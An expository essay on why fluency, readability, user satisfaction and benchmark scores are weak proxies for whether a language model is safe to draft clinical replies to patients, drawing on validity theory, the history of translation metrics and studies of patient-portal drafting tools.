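# Fluency, usability and scalability as proxy metrics for the readiness of language models

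## Proxy metrics and the claim that a model is ready

Before an organisation puts a language model to work, it wants to know whether the model will do more good than harm in that use. Finding out directly takes a long time, so organisations often use quicker measures and declare a model ready because its text reads well, users like it, it serves many people cheaply or it scores well on a standard test. These are proxy metrics, which are measures used in place of a harder one. How far anyone can rely on a proxy metric depends on how closely it tracks what it replaces, and this can differ from one use to the next.

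An imaginary hospital must decide whether to let a model draft replies to patients' messages on its online portal. A clinician would read each draft, then edit it, discard it or send it. Message volume is a real problem. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic drove a 157% rise in portal messages and that the volume has stayed high since. The hospital knows that reviewers rated the drafts easy to read, staff in a trial were satisfied with the tool, each draft costs a few cents, and the model scored well on a medical licensing exam, but nobody has counted the patients harmed by drafted replies.

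In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality. Two systems that the Mayo Clinic ran itself, built on the since superseded models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. This large gap is useful to anyone choosing among the three systems, but Cao and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes, and they state that they did not establish clinical safety.

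In the hospital's case the *target property*, meaning what the hospital actually wants to know about, is whether patients come to harm or benefit. The readability rating, the satisfaction score and the exam mark are *proxy metrics* if the hospital uses them to judge that. (Cost per message becomes one only if someone treats cheap service to many patients as a sign that the patients are better off.)

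The exam is also a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Here the task is answering exam questions, the metric is the share of correct answers, and the phenomenon is something like medical competence. The task and metric are easy to specify, but the phenomenon is open to dispute.

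A *readiness claim* says that a system is fit for a stated purpose, with stated users, under stated conditions. The hospital might claim that this version of the model, with this access to the patient's record, is fit to draft replies to non-urgent messages from adult patients, for clinicians who read every draft before sending it. If the model also answered urgent messages, or if clinicians stopped reading the drafts, that would be a different claim and would need different evidence. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) argues more generally that success at a task does not by itself establish fitness for use. It treats performance as one of four domains, alongside how people interact with a model, what operating it requires, and how an institution governs it.

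### From a score to readiness

Someone who argues from a high score to readiness relies on five premises, usually without stating most of them:

1. The system scores high on the metric.
2. Among systems of this kind, the metric tracks the target property.
3. It still does so with real users in real conditions.
4. The effort to score high has not broken the link.
5. The level reached is sufficient for the use.

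The conclusion depends on all five premises. If one is missing, the score does not establish that the system is ready, but this does not mean the system is dangerous.

A single number is not enough to establish that the system scores high. The hospital also needs a margin of error and has to know that the tested version is the one it will run, with the same instructions and access to records. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If people do the scoring, they also have to agree with one another. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and found 0.61 for empathy and 0.25 for correctness. Raters often differed by only one point on the scale, so the disagreement may be milder than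 these values suggest, but they disagreed most about correctness, which bears most directly on safety.

To show that the metric tracks harm, the hospital would need records of both the scores and what happened to patients for several systems, and the better-scoring systems would have to have done less harm. More scores on the same metric cannot show this. The systems would also have to resemble the one on offer, because an exam that separates a weak model from a strong one may be useless for choosing between two strong ones.

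The exam may miss the kinds of error that make a model's replies to patients harmful. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists assessed replies that GPT-4 had drafted to questions from simulated cancer patients. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), and of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or conveyed it badly. Errors of biomedical knowledge, which an exam is good at finding, were less often the cause. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so nobody should apply the 7.1% to a current model. The hospital would have to check whether an exam would catch the failures of newer models, because a higher exam mark doesn't show that.

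Test conditions also often differ from those of actual use. Cao and colleagues reasonably excluded messages that depended on attached images or on earlier correspondence the models could not see, but the hospital's patients will still send such messages. Of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 16 took place in simulated settings and seven in live record systems. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* cites an estimate that researchers had evaluated only 5% of published medical applications of language models on real patient care data.

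The replies patients receive depend on the clinician as well as the model, because the hospital is counting on clinicians to catch bad drafts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, replies that oncologists wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the model's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to the originals than to the replies physicians wrote unaided. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment of the patient as well as its wording, which would make clinician review a weaker safeguard than the hospital expects.

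Evidence on this point has to come from live use and include the patient's message, the draft, the reply the clinician sent, and what happened to the patient. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) already uses 146,681 sets of message, draft and final reply, gathered at Stanford Health Care over about three months. Researchers can see what clinicians changed, but to learn about harm they would have to link the sets to later events in patients' records.

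Suppose a vendor learns that the staff ratings will decide the contract. It could raise them by making the drafts more accurate or by making them warmer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue that selecting or optimising on a proxy can expose a mismatch between the proxy and an independently measured target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This can happen without anyone cheating. Cao and colleagues chose their models and prompts by average ratings for correctness, completeness, clarity and empathy, then compared the resulting systems with Epic's on those same four qualities, along with overall quality and editing effort. Using fresh messages for the comparison guards against a system that happens to suit the first batch, but not against one whose manner happens to please raters. To guard against that, the hospital would need a measure of harm that played no part in choosing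 or tuning the system, taken after tuning ended. For the exam, it would need to know whether the questions were in the model's training data.

Finally, the hospital has to set a threshold, preferably before it sees the results. The threshold has to be in terms of harm, because a rating of 4.39 out of 5 does not convert into a number of injured patients. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 drafted replies a day, one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error, and clinicians catch nine of every ten such errors. About 180 dangerous replies would then go out each year. Whether that is too many depends partly on how many dangerous replies the same clinicians send when they write unaided, and on what happens to patients who wait longer for an answer. The Mayo Clinic ratings can't be used to answer this, because Cao and colleagues did not have the raters score clinicians' own replies.

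A small sample can miss rare but dangerous errors. If a hospital checked 51 drafts and found no dangerous error, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that upper limit down to one in 1,000, it would need to check about 3,000 drafts without finding a dangerous error, and those drafts would have to answer a representative sample of its patients' messages.

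### Kinds of validity

Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of intelligence and personality, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. The hospital would need to know whether the exam mark reflects clinical judgement or mostly recall of textbook facts. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that investigators must examine construct validity whenever they accept no available outcome as a fully adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

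*Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts an outcome observed outside the test, such as whether models with higher exam marks go on to harm fewer patients. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but may still use a block test because the score predicts something he does care about. They also warn that the criterion may be no better than the test. That warning applies to the hospital if it checks its ratings against physicians' opinions of which drafts are harmful. Those opinions are probably closer to the target property than a readability score is, but they are still ratings of text by people who have not seen what happened to the patient.

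*Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other tests of the same concept, and *discriminant validity* that it agrees less with tests of different concepts. Staff ratings of the drafts' safety should agree with a pharmacist's separate audit of the same drafts, and less with ratings of their politeness. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for both kinds of validity because scores collected by the same method tend to move together whatever they are supposed to measure. In one set of school data they re-examined, classmates' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. So if the hospital's satisfaction, trust and safety figures all come from one staff survey, their agreement is weak evidence that the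 drafts are safe, because it may show little more than a general liking for the tool.

Length can mislead in a similar way. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison on 195 questions from a public forum in which evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were substantially longer, and without a check that separates quality from length, nobody can tell how much of the preference was due to better medical advice.

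The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a model's mark on the licensing exam may be good evidence that it knows pharmacology but poor evidence that it can tell from patients' messages who should go to the emergency department.

### Proxies, partial measures and preconditions

Some measures that look like proxies relate to the target property in other ways, so the hospital would be mistaken to treat them all alike.

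A *partial measure* captures one component of the target property. If the hospital counts patients injured by a medication error in a drafted reply, it measures actual harm but misses a patient with a serious infection who stayed home because a draft was reassuring. Even an accurate count can mislead because it leaves out other harms. A proxy can mislead more, because it can improve when no component of the target property has improved.

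The two are easily confused when the measure is clinicians' time. If the hospital wants to reduce its staff's workload, among other benefits, minutes spent per reply partly measure what it wants. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated something close to this, the amount of editing a draft would need, by having a language model compare drafts with replies that clinicians had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, three small models with no special adaptation averaged 0.10 for matching the content of the clinicians' replies and 0.58 for matching broad themes such as empathy or medical planning. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a Dartmouth news item on the research, reports that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would writing replies from scratch.

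That may be right, but overlap between texts is a proxy for time saved. Chen and colleagues found almost no agreement in clinical content between physicians answering the same message unaided (a kappa of 0.10), so a draft can differ from one clinician's reply and still be one that another would send. Perceived time savings can also differ from measured ones. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians felt that they were saving time, but the measured time to reply showed no statistically significant change.

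A *precondition* is something a system needs to be fit for use, but that is not enough to make it fit. Fluency, meaning how natural, grammatical and easy to read a text is, can be one. A patient is badly served by a reply about her medication that she cannot understand, even if it is correct. Unreadable drafts are therefore a reason to reject the system, but readable drafts are a much weaker reason to accept it. Suppose that every safe system writes readable drafts, and that 95 in 100 unsafe systems do too. A hospital that initially gave the system a 50% chance of being safe should raise that to about 51% after learning that its drafts are readable.

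Clinicians in the Mayo Clinic study found errors that a readability score would not have detected. One draft from the Gemini-based system, which had the highest average rating for overall quality, included advice to fast before a prostate-specific antigen test, which the reviewers marked as wrong. Another included medication that was not in the patient's chart. Cao and colleagues remark that even replies that seem clear, complete and specific to the patient may contain clinically relevant errors.

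## Fluency as a sign of quality

A reader can judge a text's fluency without consulting any other document, so fluency is one of the easiest properties of a language model to measure. For decades it was also fair evidence of a system's other qualities, because programs that wrote broken sentences usually garbled the content too. Current models rarely write broken sentences, even when the content is wrong.

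### Four properties of a text

Suppose a model writes this discharge note for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis:

> You were in hospital because your rheumatoid arthritis had flared. Your joints are much less swollen now, and your blood tests look good. Take four tablets of methotrexate once a day with food. Call us if you get a fever, a sore throat or sores in your mouth.

The physician ordered four tablets of methotrexate once a week. Doctors prescribe the drug weekly for arthritis because it is toxic at higher doses, so a patient who followed this note and took four tablets every day would take seven times the intended amount and could die.

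The note is fluent. Its sentences are natural, grammatical and easy to follow, and anyone who reads English can see this without knowing what the physician ordered.

It is also readable, which is a slightly different property. *Readability* is how little schooling or effort a text demands of its reader. A legal contract can be fluent and still hard to read. The usual measure for English is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

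grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The note has 48 words, 61 syllables and four sentences, which gives a grade of 4.1. Correcting "day" to "week" does not change the grade, because both words have one syllable.

*Adequacy* is how much of the required content a text conveys correctly. The note fails on this measure, but someone has to compare it with the physician's order to find that out.

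*Factual accuracy* is whether the statements in a text are true. It usually goes along with adequacy, but the two can differ. If the physician had ordered daily tablets by mistake, a note that repeated the order would report it adequately but mislead the patient about the right dose. A note that contains only true statements can also be inadequate, for example if it leaves out the regular blood tests that patients on methotrexate need.

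Researchers have not always distinguished these properties. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 conference papers from 2016 to 2020 in which people rated chatbots, and counted more than 27 different criteria. Fluency was the second most common, but in nearly half of the cases the raters were judging grammaticality or naturalness. Only one paper used adequacy. This is partly reasonable, because the chatbots made casual conversation and their replies had no source text to match. Adequacy matters more for a discharge note, which has to match the patient's record.

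### How researchers measured fluency

The first large evaluations of machine-written text scored fluency and adequacy separately. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised US agencies on machine translation research, published an experiment on translations from Russian. Raters scored the intelligibility of each translated sentence on a nine-point scale, without seeing the original. To measure fidelity, raters read the translated sentence and then the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much information the original added, so a higher score meant a less faithful translation. When the scores were averaged by sentence, intelligibility and fidelity correlated strongly, so at that time a translation that read well was usually faithful.

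In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA evaluated machine translation into English on five-point scales for fluency and adequacy. Raters judged fluency from the English output alone. For adequacy, they compared the output with a professional translation, piece by piece, and judged how much of its meaning the output conveyed. Both scales required paid raters, and adequacy also required a professional translation, so researchers looked for measures that a computer could calculate.

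One of these was *perplexity*, which speech recognition researchers had introduced in the 1970s. It measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of words and each p is the probability the model gave a word after seeing the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose a model gives the three words of "once a week" the probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.05. Their product is 0.008, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.008, which is 5. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely words.

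Suppose the same model gives "day" a probability of 0.5 in the position where "week" appeared, because patients take most tablets daily. The perplexity of "once a day" is then about 2.3. The wrong instruction for methotrexate gets the better score because perplexity reflects what people usually write and doesn't take the physician's order into account.

The other widely used measure was BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002. It compares a machine translation with one or more human translations of the same text. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a human translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the machine translation is too short. Papineni and colleagues took single-word matches as a sign of adequacy and longer matches as a sign of fluency,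 so BLEU combines the two in one score.

BLEU's developers reported that it correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of people who read only English and at 0.96 with those of bilingual raters. Those figures came from five sets of translations, two of them by humans, so the differences in quality were large. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU could fail when systems were closer in quality. In a 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, the system that human raters ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In 2018 Ehud Reiter reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers and concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose machine translation systems during development, but not to judge individual texts or text that was not a translation.

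*AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2025–2026 lecture for clinicians by Liao and Chen, gives an example of a metric scoring an incorrect summary above a correct one. A patient's record says that an acute kidney injury (AKI) had improved by discharge and that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had peaked at 2.1 and fallen to 1.3. The correct summary says "Had AKI that improved before discharge", and the incorrect one says "AKI worsened and creatinine rose to 2.1 at discharge". Both are fluent enough for a medical chart. ROUGE, a relative of BLEU for summaries, scores the incorrect one higher because it shares five words with the record, while the correct one shares three.

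The closest reported link between a calculated measure and human ratings of conversation came from Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and Google averaged the two results. Across versions of the model, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in that average, which suggested that developers could improve conversation just by lowering perplexity. The crowdworkers were supposed to reject replies that seemed factually wrong, but they relied on common sense, so a plausible falsehood could pass.

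For Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, the developers added measures of safety and of whether its claims agreed with known sources. In 2022 they reported that making the model larger improved conversation quality but did less for safety and factual grounding. Translation researchers moved to metrics trained on human ratings and to professional translators who mark individual errors. The title of the 2022 report on the field's main comparison of metrics included the words "Stop Using BLEU". For general-purpose models, developers still use perplexity to track training, but they now rely mostly on benchmarks and on preference ratings, which increasingly come from LLM judges (language models that score other models' answers).

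### When every system is fluent

Fluency could become a poor guide to quality even if the early researchers were right about it. A correlation describes how two things vary together, so it falls when one of them nearly stops varying. For example, university entrance exams predict grades less well among admitted students because nearly all of them scored high. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

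Suppose that across a mixed group of old and new systems, fluency and overall quality correlate at r. Then the weak systems disappear, and the spread of fluency among the rest is a fraction u of what it was. The new correlation is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose fluency and quality each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation, r, is 0.8. Quality is then 0.8 units higher on average for each extra unit of fluency. Fluency explains 0.64 of the variance in quality, and other factors account for the remaining 0.36. If the standard deviation of fluency falls to 0.2, fluency explains a variance of only (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.0256, while the variance from other factors stays at 0.36. Fluency's share of the total is now 0.0256 out of 0.3856, or about 7%, and the new correlation is the square root of that share, 0.26.

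| Remaining spread of fluency (u) | Correlation with quality (r′) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |

If the spread in perplexity were a fifth of the original, perplexity would explain about 35% of the variance even in the Meena result, down from 93%.

The formula holds only if a given difference in fluency still goes with the same difference in quality, and if other causes still produce as much variation in quality. The first condition can fail if developers tune a system to sound good, which is a separate problem from range restriction and can lower the correlation further. The second is doubtful for language models because newer systems also differ less in some of those other causes.

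In a 2020 study of machine translation, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that much of the apparent agreement between automatic metrics and human ratings was often due to a few unusually bad systems. When they removed these outliers, the metrics ranked the remaining systems much less reliably.

Fluency is still informative where systems differ in it. A hospital may learn a good deal from how well models write when it compares them in a language with little training text, or compares a very small model with a large one, but it will learn very little this way about several leading models in English.

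### Why readers trust fluent text

Readers respond to fluency, so it can do harm if it isn't a sign of quality. Psychologists have studied one reason readers respond this way.

Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. The usual explanation is that people notice the ease with which they take in a statement, which psychologists call *processing fluency*, and treat it as a sign that the statement is familiar and therefore probably true.

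Processing fluency is a property of the reader's experience, and Reber and Schwarz changed it without changing the wording. It is reasonable to expect natural, well-ordered sentences to have a similar effect, but the experiment does not show this for long medical texts.

Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it is sensible to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth if most of the statements people meet are true, because true statements then come up more often and feel more familiar. Unkelbach had shown earlier that people can learn the opposite rule when an experimenter makes the easy statements false. Until recently, someone who could write a polished paragraph about methotrexate had probably studied medicine or copied from someone who had. A language model can write one whether or not it has that knowledge, so a habit that worked well with human authors may now mislead readers.

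Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how far readers' ratings of model outputs reflect what is wrong with them. They used summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four models or by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error:

- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling (which they called fluency)
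- acting beyond a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong formatting or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

A different group rated the overall quality of the same 900 distinct outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall rating from the error marks. This method gives each kind of error a weight, roughly the number of points it takes off the rating, and sets the weight to zero if the error does too little to improve the prediction. Six of the ten kinds of error received a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones, so an output could contain a falsehood and still get a good rating.

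Fluency received no weight in the regression, but raters may still mind bad grammar. Only about 1% of the outputs had a fluency error, so fluency barely varied, which is another case of range restriction. In the usual form of the method, at the setting Hosking and colleagues chose, an error that rare would have to lower the rating by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale to receive any weight.

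The low weight for factual errors may partly reflect unreliable marks. The crowdworkers who marked the errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks lower a weight even if the errors matter a great deal to readers. General impressions also seem to have affected the marks. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the question.

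In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and this time the authors also checked a subset of 300 outputs for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The results for factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

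| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found errors roughly twice as often in the authoritative outputs as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. This may explain part of the increase in the authors' rate, but it does not explain the decrease in the crowdworkers' rate.

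Crowdworkers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker checked two outputs against the whole list of errors in less than three minutes. With so little time, it is easy to judge an output by its tone. Better-paid raters with more time would probably find more errors, and Hosking and colleagues recommend using trained and motivated annotators.

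Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68, as did complexity, at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that they cannot determine the direction of causation. Readers may like confident writing for its own sake, or better answers may seem more confident. Assertiveness and rated quality are separable to some extent, since Command 52B got similar quality ratings to Llama 2 13B with less assertive answers. The direction of causation matters more when developers train models on such ratings.

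There are three reasons for caution about the size of these effects. The authors served as the experts and knew what they were testing. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly over the five conditions, each percentage rests on about 60 outputs, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is about seven outputs. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Hosking and colleagues also varied how confident the text sounded, and all of it was already fluent. Their experiment is therefore evidence that style affects readers' judgement of facts, but it does not isolate the effect of fluency.

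Later work is consistent with this result but does not repeat the experiment. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 programming study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the chatbot's wordy, conversational style.

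Primary care physicians also missed errors in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which they reviewed drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe, yet they submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in about two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. This share is higher because some physicians edited a draft but left the error in. The study did not compare these drafts with clumsily written ones, so fluency is only one possible reason for the missed errors, alongside haste and trust in the tool.

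### Fluency and content in clinical text

Hospitals have begun to measure the fluency of AI-written text separately from its content. *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework* (Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) assessed the replies that Epic's In-Basket feature drafts to patients' messages. According to Duke AI Health's *Evaluation of AI Tools in Healthcare*, the drafts were fluent and clear but often lacked coherence and completeness. In a second project, the same group tested a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. On recordings of 40 real visits, the notes were fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and on recording new medications.

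Omissions in a drafting tool's output are especially hard to catch by reading. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI tools for clinical notes, explains that clinicians have to recognise what is absent, whereas other errors appear on the page. A note can leave out a new medication and still read smoothly. The review also cites evidence that human checking can work well, cutting clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors often leave a garbled phrase, which may make them easier to find than a language model's errors.

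Other studies of drafted replies found a similar split between manner and content:

- *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* reports that primary care physicians rated AI drafts above the replies of health professionals for communication and about equal for information. They also found the AI drafts unhelpful or irrelevant more often. The raters agreed poorly with one another, although the overall pattern held up when the researchers allowed for differences between them.
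- In Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the drafts were often usable where they expressed respect or set out common next steps. They were weaker at gathering and giving the right information and at responding to emotion. Lee and Richards reached this view by reading 201 AI replies to real patient messages.
- A review by Hu and colleagues describes a trial in which physicians kept the pleasantries from AI drafts and made substantive edits to the rest.

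Sarah Preum, who worked with Seegmiller on the Dartmouth study of editing effort, told Patient Care Online that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026). The remark fits her team's finding that drafts matched clinicians' replies better in theme than in content, though clinicians' replies also differ from one another in content.

The evidence is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and reports that evaluators often rated the drafts at least as good as clinicians' replies for informational adequacy as well as clarity. It also found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Most of the favourable studies used simulated messages or old messages with the names removed, so raters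 could not always know what a complete answer to that patient needed to include.

Evaluators can avoid treating fluency as a proxy for other qualities by scoring it separately. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin did this for summaries of patients' records, using an instrument called PDSQI-9. According to Liao and Chen, physicians score whether a summary is accurate, cited, comprehensible, organised, succinct, synthesised, thorough and useful, and whether it contains stigmatising language. Only "comprehensible" and perhaps "organised" and "succinct" concern how the text reads. The methotrexate note would score well on those and, if the rater had the physician's order, badly on "accurate".

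Seven physicians tested the instrument in 779 evaluations of summaries drawn from the records of 200 patients. Their agreement was high (0.867, where 1 is perfect). The researchers had deliberately included bad summaries, some from prompts that encouraged the model to add false information. This was a sensible way to test whether the instrument could detect them, but it also widened the range of quality, which raises agreement for the same reason that a narrower range lowers a correlation. Physicians who compare several good summaries may agree less.

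The nine scores also tended to rise and fall together, giving a high Cronbach's alpha of 0.879. Test designers usually want that, but here it leaves open whether physicians judged accuracy separately or let a good general impression raise all nine scores. A better check would be to insert one wrong dose into an otherwise excellent summary and see whether only the accuracy score drops.

### The Hong Kong comparison

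*Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared readability directly with clinical usefulness. The researchers put 25 questions from cancer survivors to four chatbots in English and in Traditional Chinese. Five clinicians rated each answer's clinical utility from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written it, and decided together whether it was unsafe. The researchers measured readability by Flesch-Kincaid grade for English and by an index of lexical richness for Chinese, where a lower figure means simpler vocabulary.

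| Model | English grade level | English utility | English unsafe answers | Chinese lexical richness | Chinese utility | Chinese unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.44 | 3.91 | 0 of 25 | 5.30 | 4.07 | 5 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.20 | 3.99 | 2 of 25 | 5.25 | 4.21 | 0 of 25 |
| HK Chat-0.6.2 | 10.59 | 3.70 | 6 of 25 | 5.24 | 4.03 | 1 of 25 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.84 | 3.61 | 4 of 25 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 2 of 25 |

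In An and colleagues' comparison of four models, easier English went with higher utility. DeepSeek wrote the easiest English, came within 0.08 points of the top utility score and gave no unsafe answers, while Kimi wrote by far the hardest English and had the lowest utility score. In Chinese, easier text went with lower utility, and the model with the simplest vocabulary scored lowest. An and colleagues correctly observe that the most readable model was not the most useful in either language, but for English this gives a misleading picture of the overall results.

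Four models are too few to establish either pattern. An and colleagues collected only one answer per question from each model and did not formally test the link, and the clinicians agreed poorly about utility (0.27). Their study is a reason not to assume that readable answers are useful, but it does not show a trade-off between readability and usefulness.

Two other results from the same study are more informative. An and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt for Gemini that told it, among other things, not to give diagnoses and to use plain language. Average utility in English rose from 3.99 to 4.68, while the grade level hardly moved, from 10.20 to 10.35. The clinicians saw a large improvement that the readability formula missed. (The clinicians who rated the new answers had also designed the prompt, so the size of the improvement may be flattering, although they did not know which answers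 came from it.)

They also scored every answer with the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, a checklist for judging how understandable a text is. In English, the four models' scores did not differ significantly, although their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 0% to 24%. After the new prompt, nearly every answer scored about 92 out of 100, so a hospital could not use the score to choose between them.

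### The case for fluency

Patients have to understand a chatbot's reply to benefit from it. Guidance for general audiences usually recommends a reading grade of 6 to 8, but all four models in the Hong Kong study exceeded that range in English. Kimi averaged nearly grade 16, the level of someone finishing a university degree.

A clearer system can help more patients than a more accurate one. Suppose one system gives correct instructions 98% of the time but only 60% of patients understand what it writes, while another is correct 96% of the time and 85% of patients understand it. If understanding doesn't depend on whether the instruction is correct, then out of 1,000 patients, 588 would get a correct instruction they understand from the first system and 816 would from the second.

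But patients understand a clearly written mistake as well as they understand clearly written advice. The first system leaves 12 patients with a wrong instruction that they understand and may follow, and the second leaves 34. If the typical mistake is an outdated phone number, the second system is clearly better. If it is an instruction to take methotrexate daily, the risk of a fatal overdose for 22 more patients could easily outweigh the benefit to the 228 who gained. A readability score cannot help the hospital decide, because it contains no information about the mistakes.

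A readability formula also doesn't measure comprehension, as An and colleagues acknowledge about the two they used. A more direct test is to give patients the note and ask them what they will take and when. If the hospital marks their answers against the physician's order rather than the note, it tests both comprehension and the note's adequacy, because a patient who repeats the note's mistaken "four tablets once a day" will not pass.

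## Usability and satisfaction scores

A large part of usability is whether people use a system's output successfully, as when a patient reads a discharge note and then takes the right tablets on the right day. Measuring this requires tracking what people do. Asking them whether they liked the system is much quicker, and evaluators often treat the answer as a measure of usability.

### What usability includes

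ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 9241-11, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context. It gives each of the three parts its own definition:

- Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals.
- Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use, relative to the results.
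- Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses to the system meet their needs and expectations.

Suppose a nurse at the imaginary hospital writes 10 replies an hour to patients' messages without the drafting tool, and 9 of them are correct and complete. With the tool she sends 12 an hour, and 9 are still correct and complete. She is faster per reply and may well be more satisfied. But her effectiveness has fallen from 90% to 75%, and her efficiency has not changed, because each correct reply still takes her 6.7 minutes.

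ISO defines usability as an outcome of use, so a tool that is usable for a nurse with the patient's record open can be unusable for a patient at home. ISO also counts people who use a system's output as users, so the patients who receive the replies are users too, and a staff survey omits them.

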